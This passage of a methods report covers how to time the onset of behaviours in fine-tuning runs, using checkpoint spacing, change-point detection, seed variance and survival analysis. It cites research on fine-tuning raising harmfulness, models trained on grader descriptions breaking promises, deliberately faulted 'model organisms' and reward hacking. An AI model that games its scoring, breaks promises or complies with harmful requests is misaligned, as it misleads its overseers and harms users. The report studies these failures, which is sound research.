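The method fails if the hardware or software doesn't repeat its arithmetic exactly. Computers round the result of each addition, so a long sum depends slightly on the order of its terms, and graphics processors often add terms in whatever order their parallel parts finish. These differences are tiny at first, but training can amplify them. Truong therefore forced the numerical libraries to use deterministic algorithms and made the program stop, not just warn, when none was available. Before measuring anything, Truong also continued training twice from early,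 middle and late checkpoints and required the weights, optimiser state and raw outputs to match bit for bit. Comparing accuracy would have been too weak a test, because two runs that have drifted apart can still have the same rounded accuracy.

Even with such precautions, repeating a run on another type of processor may not reproduce the original. *Mode Dynamics* (Honarvar, 2026), a study of how weights move together during training, explicitly does not claim bit-for-bit reproducibility across different hardware.

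When exact repetition is impossible, researchers can check for approximate repetition. *SciCheck* (2026), a method for verifying that someone carried out a claimed training run, divides the run into short segments. It stores the weights, the optimiser state and the batches used, then re-runs randomly chosen segments. It measures how far the new end point is from the recorded one, relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. This works for short stretches, and a researcher could use it to restart at step 100 instead of step 0. But a close match in weights doesn't guarantee the same onset, because a small difference could still move a steep rise by a few steps. It therefore makes sense to measure the behaviour rate again at the original checkpoints too. If the new rates disagree with the original ones, the second pass is still useful as a separate run with its own onset.

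LoRA adapters can be small enough to save at every step. At rank 32, the 300 adapters from the hypothetical 300-step run can take up less space than four copies of the matrices they modify. Researchers can evaluate a few first, then evaluate more around the steps where the rate changes, without retraining.

With every adapter saved, they can also find the midpoint of the change by repeatedly halving the range of steps to search. Once they know the final level, they evaluate step 150, find the rate above the halfway mark, try step 75, find it below, and so on. In the invented run, six evaluations narrow the midpoint to between steps 117 and 122. But one unlucky sample can send the search the wrong way. At step 122 the true rate is 17.9% and the halfway mark is 15.5%, so a sample of 400 answers will mislead the search about one time in ten. The search also reveals little about the width of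 the change.

Halving and two-pass scanning both work best when the behaviour appears once and stays. Both miss a burst of bad answers that starts and ends between two coarse checkpoints. Truong's runs show that behaviour can reverse, as accuracy sometimes fell back below 95% long after the networks had learned to add. A rule based only on current accuracy would have classed 47 of the scanned points as before the transition when they came after it.

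### More checkpoints or more answers

Sampling and judging answers costs money, so a denser grid of checkpoints usually means fewer answers at each one. Suppose the researchers can afford 12,000 answers from the fine-tuned model over the invented run. The table shows some ways of spreading them evenly across checkpoints. The fitted midpoint comes from fitting an S-shaped curve of the correct form whose start and end levels are known. A false onset occurs when a checkpoint at or before step 90 reaches a 5% threshold by chance.

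| Spacing | Answers per checkpoint | Checkpoints inside the rise | Standard error of fitted midpoint | Chance of a false onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 2,000 | 0 | 13 steps | under 1% |
| 25 steps | 1,000 | 1 | 1.2 steps | under 1% |
| 10 steps | 400 | 3 | 1.2 steps | under 1% |
| 2 steps | 80 | 13 | 1.2 steps | 32% |
| 1 step | 40 | 27 | 1.2 steps | over 99% |

When checkpoints are 25 steps apart or closer, the fitted midpoint is equally precise however the researchers divide the answers among them. A curve fit pools neighbouring checkpoints, so its precision depends on the total number of answers that fall on the slope. When checkpoints are 50 steps apart, no answers fall on the slope, and even 2,000 answers per checkpoint can't make up for that.

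The result for 25 steps looks more accurate than it is, though, because only one reading falls on the slope and the fit gets the rest of the rise from its assumed shape. If the true curve were lopsided, the researchers couldn't tell, and they could safely report only the interval from 100 to 125. Checkpoints at every step, with 40 answers each, work well for a curve fit but very badly for a rule that takes the first crossing of 5%, since two bad answers are enough to reach it. Of the even grids in the table, the 10-step grid is the safest choice because it works reasonably well with either method.

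Splitting the 12,000 answers between two stages is better still. The first stage samples 250 answers at each of 12 checkpoints, 3,000 in total, which is easily enough to distinguish 2% from 21%. The second stage uses the other 9,000 to sample 1,000 answers at each of nine checkpoints between steps 105 and 145. This reduces the standard error of the midpoint to about half a step and makes the estimated width depend less on the assumed curve.

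Measuring every checkpoint can waste a lot of processor time. In Billa's project, training a small classifier on the model's internal states at every checkpoint took about 146 of the 231 hours used. Billa estimates that the paper's claims needed only about 50 checkpoints per model, around the time each capability appeared, which would have taken about 30 hours.

### What changes when the grid changes

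Researchers can test whether a finding depends on checkpoint spacing by discarding checkpoints and repeating the analysis. Honarvar did this with five runs of a small transformer, thinning a record of one checkpoint per 100 steps until only every tenth checkpoint remained. The analysis breaks the movement of the weights into "modes", directions in which many weights move together, and counts how many account for 90% of the effect on the model's output. The average count was 3.0 with the full record and 2.0 with the sparsest. At every spacing, the five leading modes reproduced nearly all of the total effect. Their directions shifted as checkpoints were removed, however, so a claim about which particular directions matter would have been less secure than the finding that a few modes account for most of the effect.

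Some quantities necessarily depend on checkpoint spacing. Honarvar also analysed 51 public checkpoints from the training of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Each mode is derived from the changes between checkpoints, so 51 checkpoints can give at most 50 modes. Honarvar accepts that the number of modes found for this model depends on the checkpoint spacing.

Billa reports a similar check on timing. Early in training, the models' internal states collapse into a few dimensions and then spread out again, and Billa's main claim is that the low point comes before the model learns a hard task. Coarser sampling moved the estimated low point by a few hundred steps but never changed the order. This is convincing for hard tasks, because the low point typically came within the first 1,000 steps and the smallest model took 6,500 to learn the middle level of modular arithmetic. For tasks learned by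 step 400, an error of a few hundred steps could easily reverse the order. The check is also weaker than dropping checkpoints from a single run, because it compares models of different sizes that happened to have different numbers of checkpoints.

*Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) shows how uneven gaps between checkpoints can make a change appear at a point in training when nothing happened. Wilam followed 169 elements of the Python language, such as the *for* loop, through 35 checkpoints of a code model's pretraining. For each element, Wilam identified the 5% of neurons that responded most strongly and asked when that set stopped changing. Under the original rule, Wilam compared each checkpoint with a later one trained on 1.25 to 2 times as much text, and counted the set as settled once at least 70% of its neurons stayed the same from then on.

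Twelve elements appeared to settle at the same checkpoint, after 1.527 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), but this was an artefact of where the record ended. Checkpoints share more neurons the closer together they are, and near the end of training only the closest later checkpoint was still available for comparison. For one element, the same checkpoint shared 61% of its neurons with a distant checkpoint and 72% with a near one. A second version of the rule, which compared checkpoints a fixed number of steps apart, gave 13 false dates at a different checkpoint, which was also the last one it could use.

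Wilam's corrected rule requires both versions to agree, at least one checkpoint below the line before the crossing, and at least two after it. No element passes. To test whether the rule could detect a real settling, Wilam added artificial ones to the measured curves. The rule detected about 99% of abrupt settlings at every date tried and produced no false detections in unaltered curves. It missed every gradual settling added at 1 trillion tokens or later, because those were still incomplete when the record ended. A study of behaviour could run the same test by adding a rise of known date and width to a flat control curve and checking whether the chosen grid and rule detect it.

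Uneven checkpoint spacing doesn't affect a behaviour rate measured at a single checkpoint, but it can distort comparisons between checkpoints. Researchers often look for the largest jump between consecutive checkpoints. If the rate climbs steadily by 0.1 points per step, it rises one point over a gap of 10 steps and five points over a gap of 50, so a wider gap can look like a sudden transition. Dividing each rise by its gap corrects for this only if change accumulates evenly. Wilam used this correction on neurons, where change doesn't accumulate evenly, and at first concluded that the rate of change was roughly constant. Comparing checkpoints a fixed distance apart showed that it was slowing.

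### Change-point detection

Instead of choosing a threshold, researchers can use a statistical method that searches a series for the place where its behaviour changes. The simplest is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, use a version that tries every split of the $T$ checkpoints and compares the average before and after:

$$C_t = \left|\frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{i=t+1}^{T} x_i \;-\; \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} x_i\right|,$$

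where $x_i$ is the measurement at checkpoint $i$. The split with the largest difference is the change point.

PELT (pruned exact linear time) allows any number of changes. It divides the series into segments and minimises

$$\sum_{\text{segments}}\;\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{segment}} (x_i-\bar x_{\text{segment}})^2 \;+\; \beta K,$$

where $K$ is the number of change points and $\beta$ is a penalty for each. An extra change point is worth including only if it reduces the squared error by more than $\beta$. The method finds the best division exactly and saves time by discarding candidates that can no longer win. Other versions replace the squared error with a measure that also responds to changes in spread.

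In these forms, both methods assume that the series is flat, jumps, and is flat again. They will therefore find a jump in almost anything that moves. On a perfectly steady climb, the difference $C_t$ is the same at every split, so random noise decides where the "change" falls. Near the ends of the series one of the two averages rests on very few checkpoints, which makes noise most likely to win there. (Many versions of CUSUM weight the splits to prevent this, but on a steady climb they simply pick the middle.)

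PELT has a different problem with the invented run, because with checkpoints every 10 steps it reports two changes in one smooth rise. A single change point leaves a squared error of about 220, mostly because the 15.5% at step 120 fits neither side. Putting that checkpoint in its own segment cuts the error to about 40. That reduction exceeds the penalty for a second change point, which would commonly be set at about 36. The number of change points is therefore a poor measure of how abrupt a change was.

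Standard implementations also take a list of values without the training steps at which they were measured. They treat a gap of 100 steps the same as a gap of 10,000, and they give more weight to early training when checkpoints are denser there.

Manna and colleagues' results show how far the methods can disagree. They trained a language model on 100 million words and tested it on 67 categories of paired sentences, one grammatical and one not. They measured how strongly the model preferred one sentence to the other at irregularly spaced checkpoints up to step 30,800. In the nine categories where the model began with the wrong preference and later corrected it, CUSUM put the change at step 20,367 on average, while a method from the same family as PELT put it at step 6,994. CUSUM put the change at step 350, one of the first checkpoints saved, for 11 other categories, and at step 20,000 or later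 for several more. Unweighted averages would be expected to produce this clustering towards the ends. The second method detected changes in the whole distribution, so the two were not measuring quite the same thing, but reporting only one of the dates would hide the disagreement.

Researchers can also run these methods during training, as alarms. The live form of CUSUM adds up how far each new reading exceeds its normal level, minus a small allowance, and resets to zero whenever the sum turns negative. It raises an alarm when the sum passes a limit. In *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, Kakati (2026) trained image models on synthetic pictures whose underlying properties, such as brightness, were known exactly. In nine of ten standard runs, the model abruptly lost part of its ability to represent those properties. Kakati tested whether CUSUM and two related methods could detect this change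 using only the training loss and ten other common signals.

The best pairings of signal and method raised an alarm within ten epochs of the onset in only 9 of 26 declines, and they also raised false alarms in some runs without a decline. Kakati chose those pairings after seeing the results, so 9 of 26 is a favourable estimate.

The problem was largely the signals, most of which kept improving while the model got worse. One signal, which Kakati computed by mistake using information about the pictures that wouldn't be available in a real training run, caught most of the declines on time with few false alarms. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well CUSUM would work on a behaviour rate measured directly.

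### A change point from 19 checkpoints

Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, reports a transition at step 256 of Pythia-410M's 143,000-step pretraining. The study uses a steepness score, capped at 300, to measure how abruptly linguistic information becomes readable from one layer to the next. Rahbar computed the score at 19 checkpoints, spaced roughly by doubling, and ran the change-point detection algorithm PELT with a minimum of three checkpoints per segment. The average score was 39.6 before step 256 and 66.0 from then on, a rise of 67%.

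The grid's only strength is that it narrows down when an early change happened. If there was a change here, it happened between steps 128 and 256, a span of less than a thousandth of the run. With 19 evenly spaced checkpoints, the gaps would have been nearly 8,000 steps.

The evidence for a lasting change is much weaker. The later segment has ten checkpoints, and the score peaks near 300 at one of them, step 1,000. Rahbar considers that peak a likely artefact of fitting curves to noisy data from only 200 sentences per task. The other nine checkpoints average about 40, the same as before the change. The scores rise at step 256, peak, and from step 4,000 are mostly between 10 and 30, below where they started. A method that assumes flat segments can describe this rise and fall only as a shift.

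PELT also gave the nine checkpoints from the first 128 steps almost the same weight as the ten from the rest of the run. Rahbar found no change point in the larger Pythia-1.4B, whose scores swung even more widely. Much of this would be easy to check. Billa used 154 public checkpoints of the same 410-million-parameter model, so the later part of the curve could have far more points, and testing more sentences at steps 128, 256, 512 and 1,000 would show whether the early rise is larger than the noise.

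## What a random seed changes and how far runs differ

A single run shows only when the behaviour appeared in that run, however closely researchers space the checkpoints. They repeat the run with a different seed to learn how much the timing or final rate of the behaviour depended on chance. They need to interpret the repeats carefully because one seed usually controls several random choices at once, and some differences between runs have other causes.

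### Where the differences come from

Two runs of the same recipe can give different behaviour rates for at least five reasons. The table lists them with a way to test each one.

| Source | What to vary | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter initialisation | The random starting values of $A$ | Data order, examples, hardware |
| Data order | The shuffle | Starting values, examples, hardware |
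| Choice of examples | The sample taken from a larger pool | The recipe, with results averaged over several seeds |
| Hardware rounding | The number of threads or the type of processor | Every seed and setting |
| Sampling of answers | The random choices during answering | The checkpoint and the questions |

The spread across seeds usually combines the effects of initialisation and data order. To separate them, researchers can give each its own seed and train every combination, so five initialisations and five data orders would take 25 runs. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study by Dodge and colleagues, which found that the two contributed equally in fine-tuned language models. That study predates LoRA, so it didn't measure how much the randomly initialised half of a LoRA adapter matters.

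The effect of the choice of examples is harder to isolate, because new examples also come in a new order. Averaging over several seeds for each sample of data avoids this problem. The choice of examples can affect results considerably. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), researchers trained GPT-2 to classify reviews as positive or negative after flipping 40% of the labels. Accuracy was 82.3% when they flipped labels at random and 75.5% when they flipped the labels of reviews with a large influence on the model. Two random samples would usually produce a smaller difference in accuracy.

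Many fine-tuning datasets are synthetic, and a second batch of generated text could produce a somewhat different model. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's o3 on synthetic documents about what an automated grader rewards. A late training checkpoint broke an explicit promise 87% of the time after fine-tuning on documents that described a grader rewarding task completion, and 9% of the time after fine-tuning on documents that described one rewarding honesty. The error bars reflect the roughly 300 answers behind each rate and don't include variation between document sets. A 78-point gap could remain large despite a lot of such variation. At an earlier checkpoint the rates were 40% and 24%, so a shift of a few points in each would matter much more.

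Rounding differences can stop a run from repeating exactly, as the section on checkpoint spacing explained. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, measured what this does to the outcome, using a model with only 11,856 parameters that learns to add numbers modulo 10. Going from one processor thread to four changes only the order in which the program adds up its terms. With the same seeds and data, 49 of 300 runs switched between learning the general rule and failing to learn it. The total number of successes hardly moved, from 74 to 81. Moving from an ordinary processor to a graphics processor switched 19 of 100 runs, with 86 successes on one and 85 on the other. (A success here is a run whose accuracy on unseen sums reaches 70% at some point. With cut-offs of 60% and 80%, the second count ranges from 8 to 23.)

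The last source, sampling of answers, is the easiest to measure because researchers can question the same checkpoint again. They can also remove it by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model choose its most likely token every time. That isolates the effect of training but changes what the test measures. If a model gives a misaligned answer 5% of the time, its most likely answer to every question may be harmless, and the measured rate would be zero. For rare behaviours it is better to keep sampling and subtract the variance expected from it. Suppose several repeats of the invented run end at rates around 30%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With 400 answers each, sampling alone would produce a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the standard deviation between the models is about $\sqrt{5^2 - 2.3^2} = 4.4$ points.

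### Sharing a seed across conditions

Researchers often train a model and its control from the same seed. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which updates all of a model's weights, and used the same list of seeds for every condition. Two runs with the same seed therefore saw the data in the same order and started their new weights from the same values. They also ran both on the same machine.

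The benefit is easiest to see if we write the result of condition $c$ with seed $s$ as

$$Y_{c,s} = \mu_c + a_s + e_{c,s}.$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average for the condition, $a_s$ is the part of the seed's effect that all conditions share, and $e_{c,s}$ is the part specific to that combination of condition and seed. If two conditions use different seeds, the variance of the difference between their results is $2(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_e^2)$. If they share a seed, $a_s$ cancels and the variance falls to $2\sigma_e^2$.

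But $e_{c,s}$ doesn't cancel, and one seed isn't enough to estimate its size. A model and its control that both start from seed 42 are well matched, but they provide only one observation of the difference. Replication means repeating the whole pair with other seeds.

Ootani's paired runs show roughly how similar two runs with the same seed are. In the comparison of one and four threads, the two sets of 300 runs had 74 and 81 successes. If the seed had no lasting influence, outcomes would differ for about 115 seeds. They differed for 49, so the seed did matter. In the comparison of processors, chance alone would produce about 25 differences in 100, and there were 19, so a seed's result on one processor was a poor guide to its result on the other. Measured against chance, the two comparisons are quite different, although Ootani treats them as showing much the same fragility because the raw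 shares of differing outcomes (16% and 19%) are close.

Runs that share a seed can also differ randomly from the start. Zhao and colleagues point out that the starting weights one seed produces for models of different sizes have no meaningful relation to each other. The same problem arises in a sweep over adapter rank, because a larger adapter uses more random numbers and its matrices generally receive different values from those of a smaller one. Adding examples to the dataset usually changes the shuffle as well. The runs in such sweeps are in effect separate random draws, even if they all use seed 42.

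### How far fine-tuned models differ

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, studied the known tendency of fine-tuning to make models more willing to help with harmful requests, even when the training data is harmless. They trained adapters on Llama 1B and Mistral 7B, using two general instruction datasets of 14,624 examples each. They repeated every run with five seeds and tested the model on 440 unsafe requests after each of five passes through the data. The harmfulness score was the share of these requests that the model fulfilled.

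Fine-tuning raised the score substantially whatever the seed, but the size of the increase varied. Scores differed most for Llama 1B after four passes, ranging from 0.73 to 0.82, so this range is a poor estimate of the typical spread. Fraser and colleagues give it while discussing tests at a temperature of 0.7, where randomness in sampling answers adds to the differences between models. If every request had the same chance of success, sampling alone would spread five scores by about 0.05 on average, and by less if some requests nearly always succeed or fail. Differences in training therefore probably explain part of the range.

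In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) used a rank-32 adapter to train a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. They tested the model at temperature zero, so the differences between runs came from training. After weeks of comparing datasets and recipes, they retrained one configuration with new seeds. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points, which was larger than nearly every effect they had been interpreting.

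They describe training variance as roughly twice the sampling error of their 1,000-question test. They seem to be comparing the 7.7-point range with a margin of ±3.4 points, which are different kinds of quantity. If ±3.4 is the usual 95% margin, the standard error is about 1.7 points. The standard deviation across seeds, 4.4 points, is then two and a half times as large, and the variance is more than six times as large. But three runs are too few to estimate these ratios precisely. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that the true standard deviation could be between 2.3 and 27.7 points.

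The same uncertainty that casts doubt on positive results from single runs also weakens their conclusion that data selection does nothing. They trained on 15,607 examples chosen for clear reasoning, then on the same number drawn at random, and got scores of 69.5 and 69.0. But if single runs have a standard deviation of 4.4 points, the 95% margin on the difference between two runs is about 12 points, so selection could have helped or hurt by several points without showing up in this comparison.

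The same three seeds gave similar results on some other measures. All three models reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning lengths were 132, 148 and 152 words. But the share of answers that lacked the requested final line was 10%, 41% and 3%, and the run that left it out most often also had the lowest score. A researcher therefore can't assume that seed variance measured on a standard benchmark applies to a behaviour rate.

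Alderete and colleagues trained 400-million-parameter models to label prompts as safe or unsafe, using 15 seeds for most conditions, enough to compare how much each method's results varied. On one of their two architectures, full fine-tuning averaged 84.6% with a standard deviation of 0.39 points across seeds, while LoRA averaged 82.6% with a standard deviation of 1.99. Most of the extra spread came from three LoRA runs that scored between 77.7% and 80.7%. A researcher who ran only one LoRA seed and got one of these scores would have concluded that LoRA was four to seven points worse than full fine-tuning, when the average gap was two.

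After a search for the best learning rate, LoRA's standard deviation fell to 0.65 points and its average matched that of full fine-tuning. The larger spread was therefore not inherent to LoRA. Seed variance depends on the training recipe, so researchers who change the learning rate have to measure it again.

### Runs that split into groups

A mean and standard deviation describe runs well when the results scatter around a typical value, but badly when some runs acquire a behaviour and others don't. If half the repeats of the invented run ended at a rate of 30% and the other half stayed at 1%, the mean would be 15.5% and the standard deviation 14.5 points, but no run would be near the mean. With only three seeds, there would be a one-in-four chance that all the runs fell in the same group and the researcher missed the split.

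The largest differences between fine-tuning runs come from the study of noisy labels, in which researchers trained Llama 2 7B on reviews with 40% of the labels flipped. The main run scored 85.1%, and runs with three other seeds scored 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. Models trained on clean labels with those three seeds all scored about 94%. The researchers suggest that 40% is close to a critical noise level, at which small random differences decide whether training succeeds or collapses.

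Four results of roughly 96, 85, 84 and 27 are weak evidence of two distinct groups, because the damage seems to vary by degree. The collapsed run's 27% is worse than guessing between two labels, so the model may have reversed its answers or stopped giving valid ones. But these runs do show that seed variance can be small under one condition and very large under another. They also cast doubt on some of the study's other results. On a question-answering task, Llama 2 scored 79.0 with 20% of the answers corrupted, 52.2 with 30% and 73.9 with 40%. The extra noise is unlikely to have raised the score between 30% and 40%, and an unlucky seed at 30% would explain the dip.

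Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to add numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size, which was enough to show how accuracy was distributed. They tested the models on longer sums than any in training. At many sizes the models formed two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't. As size increased, the share in the successful group mostly rose gradually. But if a researcher trained just one model of each size, accuracy could appear to jump, because one model might come from the group that mostly failed and the next from the group that succeeded.

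In the dispute over emergent abilities, Schaeffer and colleagues had argued that many jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. Zhao and colleagues still found two groups of models when they used a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token of the answer. This offers a third position, in which the jumps are real differences between models but the probability of getting a successful model changes smoothly.

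In a second experiment, closer to fine-tuning, they replaced the final attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained model with half a billion parameters, with random weights. They then continued training on mixtures of news text and multiple-choice questions, with 80 runs per mixture. When questions made up 5% of the data, most models scored close to zero because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10%, one group of models still scored near zero, while the other scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. At higher proportions, all 80 models were in the second group. The split at 10% also appeared in the loss on the questions, where a statistical test rejected a single peak ($p < 0.001$). The loss on ordinary text had one smooth peak, so a researcher watching only the training loss would not have seen the split.

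Random variation between runs can produce a jump in a curve over model size, because each point comes from a separate run and an unsuccessful run can sit next to a successful one. The checkpoints in a fine-tuning study all come from one run, so a jump in the behaviour rate means that the model itself changed. Variation between runs can explain why one team sees a transition and another doesn't, but not why the curve within a run is steep.

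In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed up this work by looking at changes during training. They used the public checkpoints of Pythia models in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random initialisations of each size. In one test, the models had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. They dated the ability to the first checkpoint at which the correct number was the model's most likely next token.

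Models of the same size learned the task at different points in training, depending on their initialisation. Some of the smaller models never learned it, while all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The probability of the correct number rose abruptly, and at the same time the model changed which earlier tokens it attended to. When the researchers copied the attention patterns from after the jump into the checkpoint just before it, they recovered most of the ability.

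Most of these tests used a single prompt, partly because the date shifted slightly from one prompt to another. A behaviour rate averages over many questions, so if each question has its own date, the average will rise more gradually than the rate on any single question. The checkpoints were also 1,000 steps apart for most of training, so the dates are approximate.

Timing varied similarly in Ootani's runs. In one set of ten, every model learned the rule, but the epoch (one pass through the training data) at which accuracy on unseen sums began to rise sharply ranged from about 320 to 760. The seed changed only which sums went into the training set and their order, since all the runs began with the same pretrained weights.

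When runs change at different times, it can look as if some change and others never do. Suppose that every repeat of the invented run has the same steep curve, but that the midpoints are normally distributed around step 120 with a standard deviation of 40 steps. At step 120, about 37% of the runs would have a behaviour rate below 4%, another 37% would have a rate above 27%, and only about a quarter would be in between. Anyone who tested only that checkpoint would see two groups, although every run was going to change. Researchers can distinguish runs that change late from runs that never change only by training for longer, and even then a run that hasn't changed by the end might have changed later.

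### What carries over to fine-tuning

The numbers from these small and pretrained models don't transfer directly to LoRA fine-tuning. A model in pretraining starts from random weights and learns every ability from scratch, so an unlucky start can have lasting effects. LoRA runs all start from the same working model, whatever the seed. Replacing whole layers, as Zhao and colleagues did, is also a much larger disturbance than drawing new starting values for $A$. These are reasons to expect fine-tuned models to differ less across seeds.

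Starting from identical weights or using a larger model may not always make runs agree. Ootani's runs started from identical weights and still reached the transition at very different times. Larger models were more reliable in the Pythia experiments, but the 35-billion-parameter model that Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained still varied by 7.7 points. That model uses only about 4 billion of its parameters for any one token, and they leave open whether the routing between its parts makes it more sensitive to the seed. The Llama 2 results suggest that closeness to a threshold matters more than size. Researchers studying sudden change deliberately choose recipes near a threshold, where variation is likely to be greatest.

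Sensitivity to rounding may well be weaker in large models. Ootani does not claim that it persists at scale, and suggests that averaging over many parameters could dampen it. Still, recording the processor type and software version takes little effort, as does keeping them the same for all runs in a comparison. Ootani at first thought that graphics processors suppressed grokking, and dropped this idea only after running many seeds on both kinds of processor.

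More seriously, none of these LoRA experiments measured onset. Fraser and colleagues came closest, but their checkpoints were a full pass (about 229 steps) apart, and the main rise may have happened anywhere within the first pass. The others compared scores at the end of training or at a few fixed points. The spread in final scores can't stand in for the spread in onset, because two runs can change at very different steps and still reach the same final rate, or change together and level off at different rates. The direct measurements of onset spread described here come from arithmetic models and pretraining. The evidence across seeds for emergent misalignment itself, covered later in this report, is more limited than the evidence on either kind of spread.

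### How many seeds researchers use

The number of seeds in a study depends largely on cost. Alderete and colleagues could afford 15 per condition because their models were small. The whole project, including pilots and follow-ups, took 109 hours of rented processor time and cost \$88.60. They also cite simulations by Bouthillier and colleagues (2021) in which comparisons using one run per condition showed a false improvement about one time in ten and missed three out of four real ones.

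Studies of misaligned models usually use fewer seeds. Domingues and colleagues used one, and Schreiber and Goldstein used two. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, used five seeds for models of 7 to 20 billion parameters but only one for models of 70 billion, because larger models need more compute. They worked with "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a known fault to study it. Their 108 model organisms come from 28 combinations of model and fault, so the total includes repeats of the same combination.

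Africa and Mani then trained these models to give consistent answers and measured whether the fault got better or worse. The standard deviation of the change was often larger than its mean, so they reported mainly how often the fault became less common. Emergent misalignment became less common in 72% of 160 runs. Those runs also differ in model and training method, so the seed doesn't explain all the disagreement, but a single run could easily have given a misleading result. In the 70-billion-parameter models, consistency training seemed to make reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) more common, reversing one of the main results. Africa and Mani call this exploratory. They used only one seed for these models, so they can't tell whether the reversal is an effect of size or an unusual run.

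They also excluded runs in which the first round of fine-tuning failed to produce the intended fault. That is sensible in a study of how to treat a fault, but in a study of onset it would remove the runs that never changed and make the transition look more reliable than it is. Alderete and colleagues also dropped a seed from two of their conditions, but they used a rule they had fixed beforehand, based on answers that ran to the maximum length rather than on the score.

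If a claim is about a pattern across conditions, it can be reasonable to use a limited budget for more conditions instead of more seeds. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned a separate model on bad answers for each of 12 combinations of subject and task, such as medical advice or summaries of financial text. Misalignment spread more readily to prompts with the same task than to prompts on the same subject, and experiments on two other model families supported this. An unlucky seed could distort any one of the 12 results but is unlikely to produce the overall pattern. Kirouane and Petrocheilos similarly kept one of their recipe comparisons because it rested on 15 separately trained models, even though the 6.9-point difference was smaller than the range across their three seeds.

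## Comparing onset times when some runs never change

If a researcher trains eight seeds and sees six transitions, the other two runs have no onset time. They are still informative, because any onset in those runs would come after the last step of training. Statisticians call such runs right-censored. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends before every patient has relapsed, and their methods, known as survival analysis, suit fine-tuning runs equally well.

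### Averaging only the runs that changed

Suppose the researchers repeat the invented run with eight seeds for 300 steps each. They define onset as the step when the behaviour rate reaches 15.5%, halfway up the original rise. The last column shows what they would know if they had evaluated only some checkpoints.

| Seed | Onset | Checkpoint spacing | Onset lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 50 | 50 and 100 |
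| 2 | 104 | 25 | 100 and 125 |
| 3 | 112 | 25 | 100 and 125 |
| 4 | 119 | 50 | 100 and 150 |
| 5 | 133 | 25 | 125 and 150 |
| 6 | 168 | 50 | 150 and 200 |
| 7 | none | 25 | after 300 |
| 8 | none | 50 | after 300 |

The six runs that changed have an average onset of step 120. If training had stopped at step 125, only seeds 1 to 4 would have changed, and their average onset would be step 105. Shorter training leaves the late onsets out of the average, which makes the transition look earlier for the same recipe.

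This bias can reverse a comparison. In *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (November 2026), Hampton, Khan and Khan trained small transformers on modular arithmetic for up to 50,000 epochs. Two of their versions differed only in a constant that multiplies the network's outputs. Nine of the ten runs of the first version learned the rule, after an average of 911 epochs. All ten runs of the second learned it, after an average of 1,240. The first version looks faster only because its average leaves out the tenth run, which hadn't learned the rule by epoch 50,000.

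Some studies select successful runs on purpose. For one of its tasks, *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) screened 508 seeds and analysed the 24 that met its criteria for grokking. That makes sense for studying the internals of a network that groks, but an average onset from those runs would describe fewer than 5% of the seeds. Africa and Mani planned to include a fault in which one model passes a preference to another through training data, but they dropped it because fewer than a fifth of 25 runs acquired the preference. In a study of onset, the share of runs that failed to acquire it would have been a main result.

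Censoring matters most when a recipe only just produces the behaviour. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reports on ten grokking recipes, each trained with five seeds. The standard deviation of the onset time was typically 8% of the mean, but it reached 18% for a recipe near the boundary between grokking and not grokking, where chance could decide whether a network grokked within 150,000 steps.

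### The Kaplan-Meier estimator

Survival analysis estimates $S(t)$, the probability that a run is still unchanged after step $t$. The standard method, which Wang, Li and Reddy (2017) describe in *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis*, is the Kaplan-Meier estimator:

$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_j \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_j}{r_j}\right).$$

Here the $t_j$ are the steps at which at least one run changed, $d_j$ is the number of runs that changed at $t_j$, and $r_j$ is the number still training and unchanged just before $t_j$.

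In the example, all eight runs are unchanged before step 84, when one changes, so the first factor is 7/8. One of the remaining seven changes at step 104, so the second factor is 6/7 and the product is 6/8. The estimate falls by 1/8 at each onset, reaches 0.5 at step 119 (the median onset), and stays at 0.25 after step 168. The calculation doesn't require an assigned onset time for seeds 7 and 8.

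When every censored run lasts to the end, the estimate is just the fraction of runs that have not yet changed. The method is more useful when a run ends early. Suppose the job for seed 8 crashed at step 125, before any change. The estimate is still 0.5 after step 119, but only three runs are left before step 133, so it falls to 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.33 at step 133 and to 0.17 at step 168. Seed 8 counts as unchanged until step 125, and the remaining runs determine how far the estimate falls after that.

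The method assumes that runs end early for reasons unrelated to when they would have changed, such as a full disk. Stopping runs because their behaviour rate has started to climb violates this assumption. It removes the runs that are about to change, so the estimated onset is too late.

### Turnbull's estimator for onsets between checkpoints

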